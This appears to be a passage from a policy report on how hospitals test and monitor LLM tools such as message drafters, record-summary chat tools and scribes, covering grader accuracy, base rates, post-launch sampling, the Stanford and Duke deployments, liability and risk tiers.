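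Overall agreement can hide poor detection of particular errors. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic test of a grader on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a chatbot. Physicians had judged 357 of the chatbot's responses incorrect, including incomplete answers and needless emergency warnings. The grader caught 322 of these and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct ones. This is a strong result, especially since the grader and the chatbot used the same base model.

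The Stanford grader of message drafts did worse. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts, while the grader flagged only 36, so it missed at least 21. These results are from the better of two versions, which had access to up to five past replies to similar messages. That access raised the grader's exact agreement with the physician from 33% to 50% of drafts.

LLM graders are less reliable at judging omissions. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, an LLM grader and an ophthalmologist agreed well on whether answers to eye questions were accurate (kappa 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately on whether they were complete (0.44). The ophthalmologist and a junior doctor reached 0.57 on completeness, so part of the difficulty is that completeness is hard to judge.

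Pakull and colleagues found more serious problems with six graders of German clinical text. The most sensitive grader missed 10% of the harmful errors in patient letters and raised many false alarms, and the least sensitive missed 87%. When the graders compared two discharge summaries, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 17% to 34% of the verdicts. The graders were also biased towards LLM-written text. Experts preferred the human summary in 85% of comparisons, but a grader chosen for its good agreement with them picked it in only 66%. A hospital that used such a grader to compare AI drafts with its doctors' replies would get a result biased towards the drafts.

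All six were open-weight models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The strongest closed models of late 2026 may do better, but a hospital would still need to test them as graders. More detailed instructions made most of the Essen graders worse at scoring quality but helped several detect harmful errors, so even changes to the grader's prompt that seem sensible need to be tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may not perform equally well at another hospital and suggests running the grader itself silently first.

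### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

Even a good grader raises mostly false alarms if serious errors are rare. Take 10,000 drafts, 1% of which contain a serious error, and a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

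Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or 14%. At the Mayo Clinic, 87% of flags were right, but 28% of the chatbot's responses were incorrect. If only 1% of the responses had been incorrect and the Mayo grader's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, only about 14% of its flags would have been right too.

A grader like this is still useful for choosing which drafts clinicians should read. Clinicians who spend 48 hours reading the 575 flagged drafts find 80 serious errors, compared with about six if they spend the same time reading 575 random drafts.

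It is much less useful for measuring the error rate. The hospital could correct the grader's count for its known mistakes:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 5.75% of drafts flagged, this correction gives the true error rate, 1%. But if the specificity is 94% and the hospital believes it is 95%, the grader will flag 6.74% of drafts and the corrected rate will be 2.3%, more than double the true rate. A pass mark for rare errors therefore has to be based on drafts that people have read, including some that the grader didn't flag.

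### What to monitor after launch

After launch, the hospital can collect most signals automatically from the tool's logs. Each has a blind spot:

| Signal | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Dates of changes to the base model, prompt and interface | Changes that the vendor doesn't announce |
| Inputs | Share of drafts for which retrieval found no notes, medicines or results | Retrieval of the wrong passages |
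| Sampled errors | Serious errors in a random sample each month | Rare errors |
| Edits | Share of words changed, by department | Whether an edit fixed an error or only the style |
| Unedited sends | Share sent unchanged, and the seconds between opening and sending | Whether a quickly sent draft was sound |
| Complaints | Reports from patients and staff | Errors that nobody notices |

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors edit drafts or send them unedited, but these counts are ambiguous, so they are most useful when compared with the error rate in a sample of drafts. If doctors edit less while the error rate in new drafts stays the same, they are probably reading less carefully. If edits and errors both fall, the tool has probably improved.

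Complaints are the weakest signal. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report that only about 5% of users of ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for asking questions about a patient's record, gave feedback on its answers. Of the ratings on summaries of a patient's history, 73% were positive, although automated checks found two or more unsupported claims in half of the summaries sampled. Many of those claims may have been trivial, but users could also have missed important ones. Complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026).

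A small monthly sample can catch a large rise in serious errors. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 drafts a month, which takes about four hours, and two or more serious errors trigger an investigation. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, this rule causes about one false alarm a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the rule catches the change within a month 72% of the time and within two months 92% of the time. A rise from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for many months.

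The hospital can also keep the tool silent for a random 5% of messages after launch. Withholding sepsis alerts for some patients is hard to justify once staff depend on them, but a doctor who gets no draft writes the reply as before. Those replies show how clinicians write when no AI draft has influenced them.

Few health systems have the software to do all this automatically. A group of health system leaders convened by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports in *AI Monitoring* that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that methods for monitoring generative AI are still unsettled. At a minimum, the group calls for monitoring on a fixed schedule, with named measures and thresholds that trigger a formal re-evaluation.

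### Changes that call for a retest

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that the performance of LLMs varies with prompts, changes in medical knowledge and the setting, rather than decaying as risk scores do when patients change. If so, retesting after each important change will catch more problems than a yearly test, although the hospital still needs the monthly sample to detect unannounced changes.

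*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes to models, prompts, knowledge sources, interfaces and permissions as reasons to consider testing again. Extending the tool to new users or new kinds of message would be another reason, as would exceeding the monthly error threshold. Hospitals can't control the timing of all these changes. Executives at the Los Angeles meeting described by Digital Health Insights expected nearly every product they buy to include AI components updated on the vendor's schedule.

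After a small change, such as an edited sentence in a prompt, a full retest would be wasteful. The hospital can instead rerun a saved set of messages and have clinicians read only the drafts that differ in substance. A new base model should go through a new silent test, because it may fail on messages that the old one handled well. Stanford reruns a saved test set for each of its automated tasks whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying model. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' data to catch retrieval failures and changes in how staff document care. The hospital should regularly add new cases to the saved set, or engineers will end up tuning the prompt to the old ones.

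The automated grader has to stay fixed while the tool changes. If both change in the same week and the measured error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the tool may have improved or the grader may have become more lenient.

### What Stanford and Duke did

Stanford and Duke have published unusually detailed accounts of launching an LLM tool. Both first released the tool to a limited group and measured its output, instead of hiding the output from clinicians.

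Stanford began testing ChatEHR with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. In July, software split 447 of the tool's summaries into individual claims and checked each one against the record. It found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.74 had no basis in the record and 1.75 contradicted it. Staff who reviewed the errors mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, or actions attributed to the wrong person. Executives reviewed the pilot's results in August and approved the launch, and about 7,000 clinicians became eligible to use the tool in September.

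After launch, Shah and colleagues applied the same check to a 10% sample of conversations and found 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, so the pilot had predicted performance in wider use quite well. But checking each claim against the record can't detect omissions, so a summary that left out a cancer diagnosis could get a perfect score. Use has since grown to more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab.

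Two earlier Stanford pilots show how much results depend on the task. In one, physicians found two-thirds of LLM pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable. In the other, nurses found only an eighth of LLM-drafted shift summaries usable.

Duke's randomised trial of Scout ran from September to December 2025 in seven specialties. Clinicians finished tasks in 38% less time with the tool, and it met the preset quality criteria. Reviewers also checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found no fabrication. By the 3 ÷ n rule, up to 1.6% of claims could be fabricated. At that rate, more than a quarter of 20-claim answers would contain at least one fabrication, if fabrications are spread at random. The true rate is probably much lower, but 187 claims are too few to establish that.

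A security review followed in early 2026. Testers could not get Scout to reveal one patient's data in another patient's chart, but they found that Duke needed independently verifiable logs of prompts and answers. Duke fixed this before opening the tool to 8,306 clinician accounts in July. Another 1,768 people started using Scout in the next 29 days, compared with 867 over the previous ten months. A hospital that waits until after launch to set up monitoring may miss most of its clinicians' first attempts to use the tool.

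After the trial, between May and July 2026, Duke also replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire record with a two-year window, which largely limited the amount of text the model had to process. In May, 32% of tasks had used the full record. The change could make answers more focused, but it could also leave out an operation from 2019. Yeh and colleagues did not re-evaluate accuracy in their study of the launch, so the trial's finding on completeness may not apply to the current tool.

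Kaiser Permanente ran a 10-week pilot of a visit scribe in early 2024 before releasing it across 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. In *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, Greene describes the feedback loop from clinicians as the key to safe deployment. Some clinicians notice few errors, so this feedback loop works better with independent checks of a random sample.

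### Where a silent test fails

Silent testing works well for message drafts because the input doesn't depend on the tool. It works even better when an LLM's output is used to calculate a score, as in UC San Diego's COMPOSER-LLM, which uses an LLM about ten times a day to help resolve uncertain sepsis predictions (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). A hospital could test such a system the same way as the ESM.

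A chat tool has nothing to run silently until someone asks a question. Duke's users wrote 46,485 different prompts in 11 months, and Stanford's software sorted its users' questions into 849 groups of medical tasks. A committee can test common tasks, such as summaries, in advance, but it can't anticipate the rest. About a quarter of Stanford's sessions also included follow-up questions, which depend on the previous answer. Most of the testing therefore has to happen during a limited release, using logs of what people ask.

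A silent test could find harmful recommendations, but it also couldn't show how many of them clinicians would adopt, or how often the tool would lead clinicians to correct their own mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient encounters at 16 clinics in Kenya, where an LLM commented on clinicians' notes. Physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. In another 118 encounters, the clinician's first version contained a risk that the final version fully removed.

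Scribes fall in between. With patients' consent, a hospital could record ordinary visits and generate notes that no doctor sees. But doctors behave differently when they know a scribe is listening. One who normally examines a patient's lungs in silence may start saying "lungs clear" aloud so that the finding appears in the note. In a silent test, that doctor would say nothing, and the test would count an omission that wouldn't occur in real use. The test would also miss errors that arise when a doctor talks to the patient and dictates to the software at the same time.

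*Beyond Time Saved* suggests a check during real use. For about one visit in 20, the clinician writes her own brief note before reading the scribe's draft, then compares the two. This takes a few extra minutes a day, and writing her own note first makes her more likely to notice what the draft left out.

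## Should approval depend on local validation and monitoring

The argument for making approval depend on a local test rests on five claims:

1. A vendor's accuracy figures may not hold at the hospital that buys the tool.
2. The hospital's committee can't tell from documents whether they will.
3. A local test can tell.
4. The harm that testing avoids is worth more than the testing costs.
5. All of this is at least as true of LLM tools as of sepsis scores.

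There is strong evidence that vendors' performance figures may not apply locally. Version 1 of the ESM performed below Epic's range at all nine hospitals in one network. Version 2 roughly matched Epic's AUROCs, but each site still needed its own threshold. The evidence on LLM tools is more limited but similar, since the same three AI scribes made errors in a larger share of notes from UK primary care than from US outpatient visits.

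A hospital can't rely on documents alone, because even an honest account of version 2 at MetroHealth would have led OHSU to expect far fewer false alerts than it got. The Norwegian Directorate of Health says that vendors often keep a model's logic secret for commercial reasons, and it therefore calls validation on an organisation's own data a key method. Epic's AUROC for version 2 was about right, but its figure for version 1 was misleading, and it would have been reasonable for a hospital to trust either.

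Local tests are good at finding common faults, such as the image format that broke Toronto's kidney model, but they often miss rare ones. A silent test also can't show whether patients benefit. Local testing can also justify keeping a tool. After running version 1 silently, MetroHealth ran a trial in which patients got antibiotics sooner. A committee that had seen only Michigan's AUROC might well have rejected the same alert.

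The weakest claim is that the harm avoided exceeds the cost. Nobody has measured how many patients untested LLM tools injure, or how many of those injuries a local test would prevent. Hospitals are rapidly adopting scribes and message tools, but Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) write in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that evaluation of these tools' health effects has been very limited. Medical Brief quotes Angus as saying that the most widely adopted tools have been the least evaluated.

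The answer depends on how much testing costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose, for example, that testing a message drafter costs $20,000 in staff time, and one drafter in ten has a fault the test would reveal. Without the test, the fault would put a serious error into 0.1% of replies for a year, and one in 50 of those errors would injure a patient.

| Messages a year | Injuries a year from a faulty tool | Average injuries avoided per test | Cost per injury avoided |
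|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.2 | $100,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | $2 million |

Each of these inputs is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of ten. But the benefit of a test is proportional to the number of patients a hospital has, while the cost hardly depends on it. Testing is therefore probably worthwhile for a large health system and much harder to justify for a small hospital that has to do it alone.

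### How far the sepsis model is a guide to LLM tools

Hospitals that bought version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model relied mostly on Epic's own tests, and hospitals that buy LLM tools usually rely on the vendor's tests too. They may have less recourse if those tests mislead them, because most AI vendors explicitly disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*.

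Differences between sites also matter for LLM tools, because these tools depend on local data and habits. Lubell's *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* describes an AI agent at Rush University System for Health in Chicago that gave out the wrong clinic hours. The agent was repeating what Rush's systems contained, although the error looked like a hallucination. No vendor could have found this fault in its own tests, because it came from the way Rush updated its website. Clinics emailed new hours to the marketing department, which emailed the website provider, so the published hours were always two or three days old.

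Silent updates are a bigger problem for LLM tools than for version 1, whose weights never changed. Suchyta (2026), in *Hidden Risks in Medical Technology Contracts*, warns that vendors are adding AI to existing products under old contracts that renew automatically. A hospital may therefore be using an AI tool its committee does not know about.

The comparison is also weaker because Epic built version 1 on patients from three health systems, so the model could learn practices specific to those places. Developers train a general LLM on a vast range of text, and its knowledge of drug interactions is unlikely to vary much between hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* nevertheless argues that general-purpose models need more than general-purpose evaluation, because clinical needs, data and ideas of benefit differ between settings. A hospital can accommodate both points by relying on outside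 tests of the base model's medical knowledge and testing for itself how the tool handles retrieval, local abbreviations and workflow.

LLM output also lacks a single right answer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) compared drafts with the replies doctors had sent, but a draft can differ from the doctor's reply and still be good. This rules out a single accuracy figure like the AUROC. Serious errors are easier to count, because reviewers who disagree about tone will usually agree that confusing nifedipine with ibuprofen is an error. Sepsis had a similar problem, since established definitions differ on which patients have it.

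A clinician usually reads an LLM's text before anyone acts on it. This is an advantage over a sepsis score, which gives clinicians no alert to question when it misses a patient. But when a draft omits something, the clinician similarly has little to prompt a check.

LLM tools are also harder to approve because a single tool may write notes, suggest treatments and reply to patients, whereas the ESM only predicts sepsis. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that the team deploying such a tool define its range of uses and assess safety across that range. Under that approach, a good result for notes would not count as evidence that the tool's treatment advice is safe.

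LLM tools need at least as much local testing of their integration and updates as sepsis scores do, but probably less of the underlying model.

### Cost, duplication and small hospitals

The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main lobby group, argues in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that some rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for governance and continuing measurement, and that many have not deployed AI tools as a result. The staff shortage is real, but it hasn't kept small hospitals from using LLMs. In the 2025 national survey, critical access hospitals were almost as likely as otherwise similar hospitals to use generative AI. The likelier danger is that they use it without testing it.

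Large hospitals complain about cost too. Brian Anderson, who leads CHAI, said that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals spends millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. He didn't name the hospital, and the sum presumably covers far more than reading a few hundred drafts. Still, a rule that made every hospital build such a programme would exclude most of them, because nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI*.

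The same article objects that thousands of hospitals would repeat the same work. Hospitals don't each assess every physician's competence from scratch, because state licensing agencies do that for them. In Britain, interviewees for Health Education England's *Local validation* also doubted that every site could sustain the work, and suggested that local specialists or central bodies take it on.

This objection is largely correct, but the comparison with physicians supports combining shared tests with local checks, not ending local checks. A hospital doesn't re-examine a licensed surgeon in anatomy, but it does review the surgeon's first cases there. Similarly, one shared test could measure how often an AI scribe confuses drug names. Each hospital would then check only that the scribe works with its own records, microphones and staff.

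### Delay and new versions

Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department (HHS), favored moving quickly on AI, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *'Faster is better' for AI, HHS' Jim O'Neill says*. Officials at a June HHS briefing, *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), also described an aggressive push for adoption, but they said public comments had asked for better evaluation and benchmarks.

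The best-documented benefit of most hospital LLM tools is that they save time, whereas for a tool that saves lives, every month of testing would mean more deaths. The time lost to a delay can be estimated. Suppose a tool drafts replies to 100,000 messages a year, and clinicians use 20% of the drafts and save 20 seconds on each. The tool saves about 111 hours a year, so a four-week silent test would lose about nine hours, which is less than the time needed to read the test drafts.

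Delay is a bigger drawback with scribes. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours. At that rate, 200 full-time clinicians who waited four weeks for a scribe would spend roughly 900 more hours in the record. That is a good reason to test scribes during a limited release, especially as silent tests of scribes are awkward.

Norden and Mate, in *Why LLMs demand a rethink of healthcare AI governance*, object that periodic committee reviews can't keep up because companies keep changing the underlying models, and they want continuous, automated monitoring instead. They run a digital health company, so they may have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but they are right that a test applies only to the version tested. Jeff Gautney, Rush's chief information officer, thinks today's tools may be out of date within 12 to 18 months.

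The value of a local test depends on how long the hospital can keep the version it tested. If it can keep that version for a year, a four-week test is informative for most of that time. If the vendor changes the model every week, the test is mainly useful for finding faults in the hospital's own connections, and monitoring has to catch other problems. In both cases, it makes sense for the committee to approve a named version instead of a product.

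### Small samples and clinician review

Finding no serious errors in a test of 300 drafts can make a hospital too confident. Even if that result means the serious error rate is below 1%, clinicians who use 20,000 drafts a year could still use nearly 200 with serious errors. Angus and colleagues object more broadly that most standards for responsible AI focus on monitoring safety or complying with procedures, neither of which shows that a tool improves patients' health.

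A committee can limit this false assurance by recording the result as "below 1%" instead of "passed". Skipping the test would leave the hospital just as uncertain about rare errors and unaware of the common ones too.

Others argue that clinician review is enough protection. US law partly reflects this view, since decision-support software can be exempt from device regulation if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The American Hospital Association relies on that exemption to argue that such software should not be subject to evaluation and monitoring standards. In *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Neal Chawla of WakeMed, a health system in North Carolina, stresses that a human has always stood between WakeMed's AI and the patient.

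An experiment by Biro and colleagues suggests that this protection is weak. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

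At that rate, clinician review would reduce a serious error rate of 1% only to about 0.7%. The experiment was small and involved no real patients, so doctors may be more careful in practice, or less careful when they are busy. Ratwani's figure of 75%, cited earlier, probably comes from the same experiment, so it isn't independent support. But a hospital that relies on clinician review has good reason to measure how well it works, which requires having someone else check what clinicians send.

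### Alternatives to testing at every hospital

The alternatives differ mainly in whether they would find a fault in the hospital's own systems and whether they would find it before patients are exposed.

| Alternative | Finds faults in the hospital's own systems | Finds faults before patients are exposed | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assurance laboratory | No | Yes | The laboratory |
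| Pooled testing by hospitals | Yes, if each contributes cases | Yes | The hospitals jointly |
| Vendor-supplied test kit | Yes | Yes | The vendor designs it and the hospital runs it |
| Staged release with monitoring only | Yes | No, but fewer patients are exposed | The hospital |
| Federal review | No | Yes | The vendor and the FDA |
| Contract terms that shift the duty | Only if the vendor tests on site | Only if the vendor tests before launch | The vendor |

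CHAI proposed the best-known version of shared laboratories in late 2023, and Anderson promoted a national network of about 30. Startups and their investors told Reader (2024) that the laboratories were unproven and might unfairly benefit the organisations running them. CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. According to Gizmodo, O'Neill later told Politico that nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors for analysis.

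CHAI dropped the idea around the start of 2025. Anderson has since called it a misstep and says hospitals turned out to care more about monitoring after launch. Smaller projects continue. The company BeeKeeper AI tests heart-failure models on data from two medical schools, and the American Heart Association is planning a laboratory for cardiovascular models. *Misaligned by design* proposes that Nordic primary care spread the work across regional centres under existing public bodies. This would answer the complaint about competitors and keep tests close to the local language and patients.

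A laboratory doesn't have the hospital's records, staff or workflow. IHI similarly warns that laboratories can fall short if their test environments don't reflect real care settings. This problem is harder to solve than conflicts of interest, which are also a fair criticism but could be fixed by different ownership.

Pooled testing avoids much of this problem. Suppose ten hospitals on the same record system agree to test the same version of a drafter against the same list of serious errors, and each reads 80 of its own drafts. If none of the 800 drafts contains a serious error, the overall error rate is probably below 0.4%. A single hospital that found no errors in 80 drafts could conclude only that its rate was probably below about 4%. Pooled testing would probably also detect a serious fault at one site, since a hospital with an error rate of 4% would have a 96% chance of finding at least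 one error in its 80 drafts. It is less reliable for smaller differences, because a hospital with a rate of 1% would find no errors almost half the time.

The hospitals would have to report each site's results as well as the average, because accuracy can vary widely even within one network, as it did with version 1 of the ESM. They would also need a way to share bad results without inviting lawsuits. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours. They also describe a working example in radiology, where the American College of Radiology automatically collects results for certain AI tools from participating organisations and reports back to each one. Pooling seems the most promising alternative for small hospitals.

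A vendor's test kit could make local testing cheaper by supplying the software, forms and analysis. But the vendor could choose cases its product handles well. The hospital can reduce this risk by drawing the sample and choosing the readers itself. Relying on vendors to monitor their own products is riskier, and Norden and Mate call it a conflict of interest.

WakeMed releases tools in stages without a silent test, starting with small pilots among engaged clinicians. For chat tools, there may be no better option. For message drafts, a silent test takes a few weeks and exposes no patients to the drafts, so a large hospital seems to have little reason to skip it.

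Some of the researchers at the JAMA Summit, a meeting on AI that produced Angus and colleagues' report, support federal review. Michelle Mello, a law professor and co-author, said in Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* that evaluation and regulation haven't kept pace with adoption. But *New guidance on responsible use of AI* notes that the FDA would need a much larger budget to review every health AI tool. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) favors lighter regulation, asking the agency to make permanent its lenient approach to software that offers only one recommendation.

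Device makers also oppose universal monitoring rules. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after launch, according to MedTech Dive. Version 1 of the ESM is a counterexample. Its weights were fixed, but its alerts surged in April 2020 because the patients had changed.

### Who is liable

Hospitals and surgeons would prefer vendors to do the monitoring. In its 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association argued that vendors must be "responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", and the American College of Surgeons took a similar position. Vendor monitoring makes sense for faults in the product, because a vendor can fix them for every customer at once. But a vendor can't easily tell whether a hospital's doctors have stopped reading the drafts.

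When a tool injures someone, the law currently tends to hold its users responsible. Medical Economics (2026) reports that in most states the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation that reaches patient care. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* states that the employing hospital can also be sued for malpractice if a physician negligently follows a flawed recommendation.

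Few courts have ruled on such cases. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries from AI or other software, including some outside health care. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a screening program classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians proceed but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision.

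Patients who sue developers usually have to identify a specific design defect, not just show that the software made an error. Finding such a defect is hard in an ordinary program and harder in an LLM. The hospital and its doctors may be easier to sue, even if they had no way of knowing about the fault.

Local testing has an uncertain effect on a hospital's legal position. Courts may treat the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance as evidence of reasonable care, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, so a hospital that never tested a tool could look negligent. This puts small hospitals that can't afford to follow the guidance at legal risk, although courts may take their resources into account. But a hospital that tests a tool, finds a serious fault and launches it anyway has created evidence against itself. Mello and Guha think courts could eventually view even refusing to adopt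 AI as harmful.

Contracts can shift some of the cost. Mello and Guha regard this as a buyer's market, in which hospitals can bargain for the developer to pay for errors in the output while the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. That division may be hard to apply to LLM tools. If a draft ignores last week's kidney test, the vendor may blame the connection to the hospital's records and the hospital may blame the model. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors typically try to exclude responsibility for outputs, particularly if the hospital has customised the model. A hospital that improves a prompt after a local test could therefore weaken its claim against the vendor, unless the contract allows such changes.

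Even a generous indemnity pays only after an injury. It gives the vendor a reason to prevent errors, but the committee can't use it to estimate how many will occur.

### Requirements that rise with possible harm

A tiered rule that requires more evidence for tools that could do more harm is easier to defend than one rule for every tool, because the value of testing depends on how much harm it can prevent. Mello and Guha propose judging a tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The first three are a good basis for tiers. The fourth helps a hospital manage its legal costs, but including it could lead to less testing of tools that injure patients who are unlikely to win in court.

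| | Billing aid | Message drafter | Triage adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggests billing codes from the chart | Drafts replies that clinicians edit | Tells patients whether to seek emergency care, book a visit or stay at home |
| A serious error | A diagnosis the patient doesn't have | No advice to seek urgent care | Telling a patient with a heart attack to stay at home |
| Who might catch it | A coder or the insurer | The clinician, though many miss errors | Perhaps nobody |
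| Before approval | Coders check a sample of charts | Silent test with blind grading and a separate urgent sample | Silent test with several hundred urgent cases, then a release in which a nurse confirms all advice |
| After launch | Audit every few months | Monthly sample and retests after changes | Follow-up of patients told to stay at home, and a retest before every new version |

The billing aid belongs in the lowest tier only if its codes stay out of the patient's medical record. A false code in the record could mislead the next doctor, and it could change the patient's sepsis score because the ESM uses diagnoses as inputs.

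Validating the triage adviser takes far more data than validating the drafter. To show that the adviser misses fewer than about 1% of urgent cases, a hospital needs roughly 300 urgent cases without a miss. If 2% of contacts are urgent, the hospital would have to collect 15,000 contacts or deliberately select urgent ones. A controlled trial would be better still. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, is funding heart-failure agents that would triage patients and even change their medications. It plans to test them in randomised trials at health systems and to fund separate tools for supervising them.

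Small hospitals could meet the lower requirements with help. For a billing aid, they could accept another hospital's results. For a drafter, they could join a pool and read about 60 of their own drafts to look for common local faults. Similar concessions would be risky for a triage adviser. A hospital that can't test one, alone or with a partner, is probably better off having nurses continue to advise patients by telephone.

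Risk tiers have wide support in principle. Parkview Health in Indiana already classifies tools as high, medium or low risk, and puts those that influence diagnosis or treatment through several rounds of validation. Joyce and colleagues, the American Hospital Association and the device makers all favour monitoring in proportion to risk. Norden and Mate would set controls by use instead of by product, so a human would review a note from intensive care but might not review one from a routine visit.

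Opponents mostly object to which tools the requirements would cover. In a letter about FDA rules, the American Hospital Association asks that federal measurement standards exclude decision support and administrative tools, which could exempt many of the LLM tools that hospitals use. A hospital's own committee could still set stricter requirements.

Some patients want a broader definition of harm. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that faulty AI can cause extra visits, extra tests and distress, which standard reports rarely record. Tiers based only on deaths and serious injuries would give these harms little weight. Angus and colleagues raise a related problem with business software. A tool that schedules operating rooms doesn't give treatment advice, but it can change how long patients wait for urgent surgery, and a hospital that classed it as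 administrative might never check for that effect.
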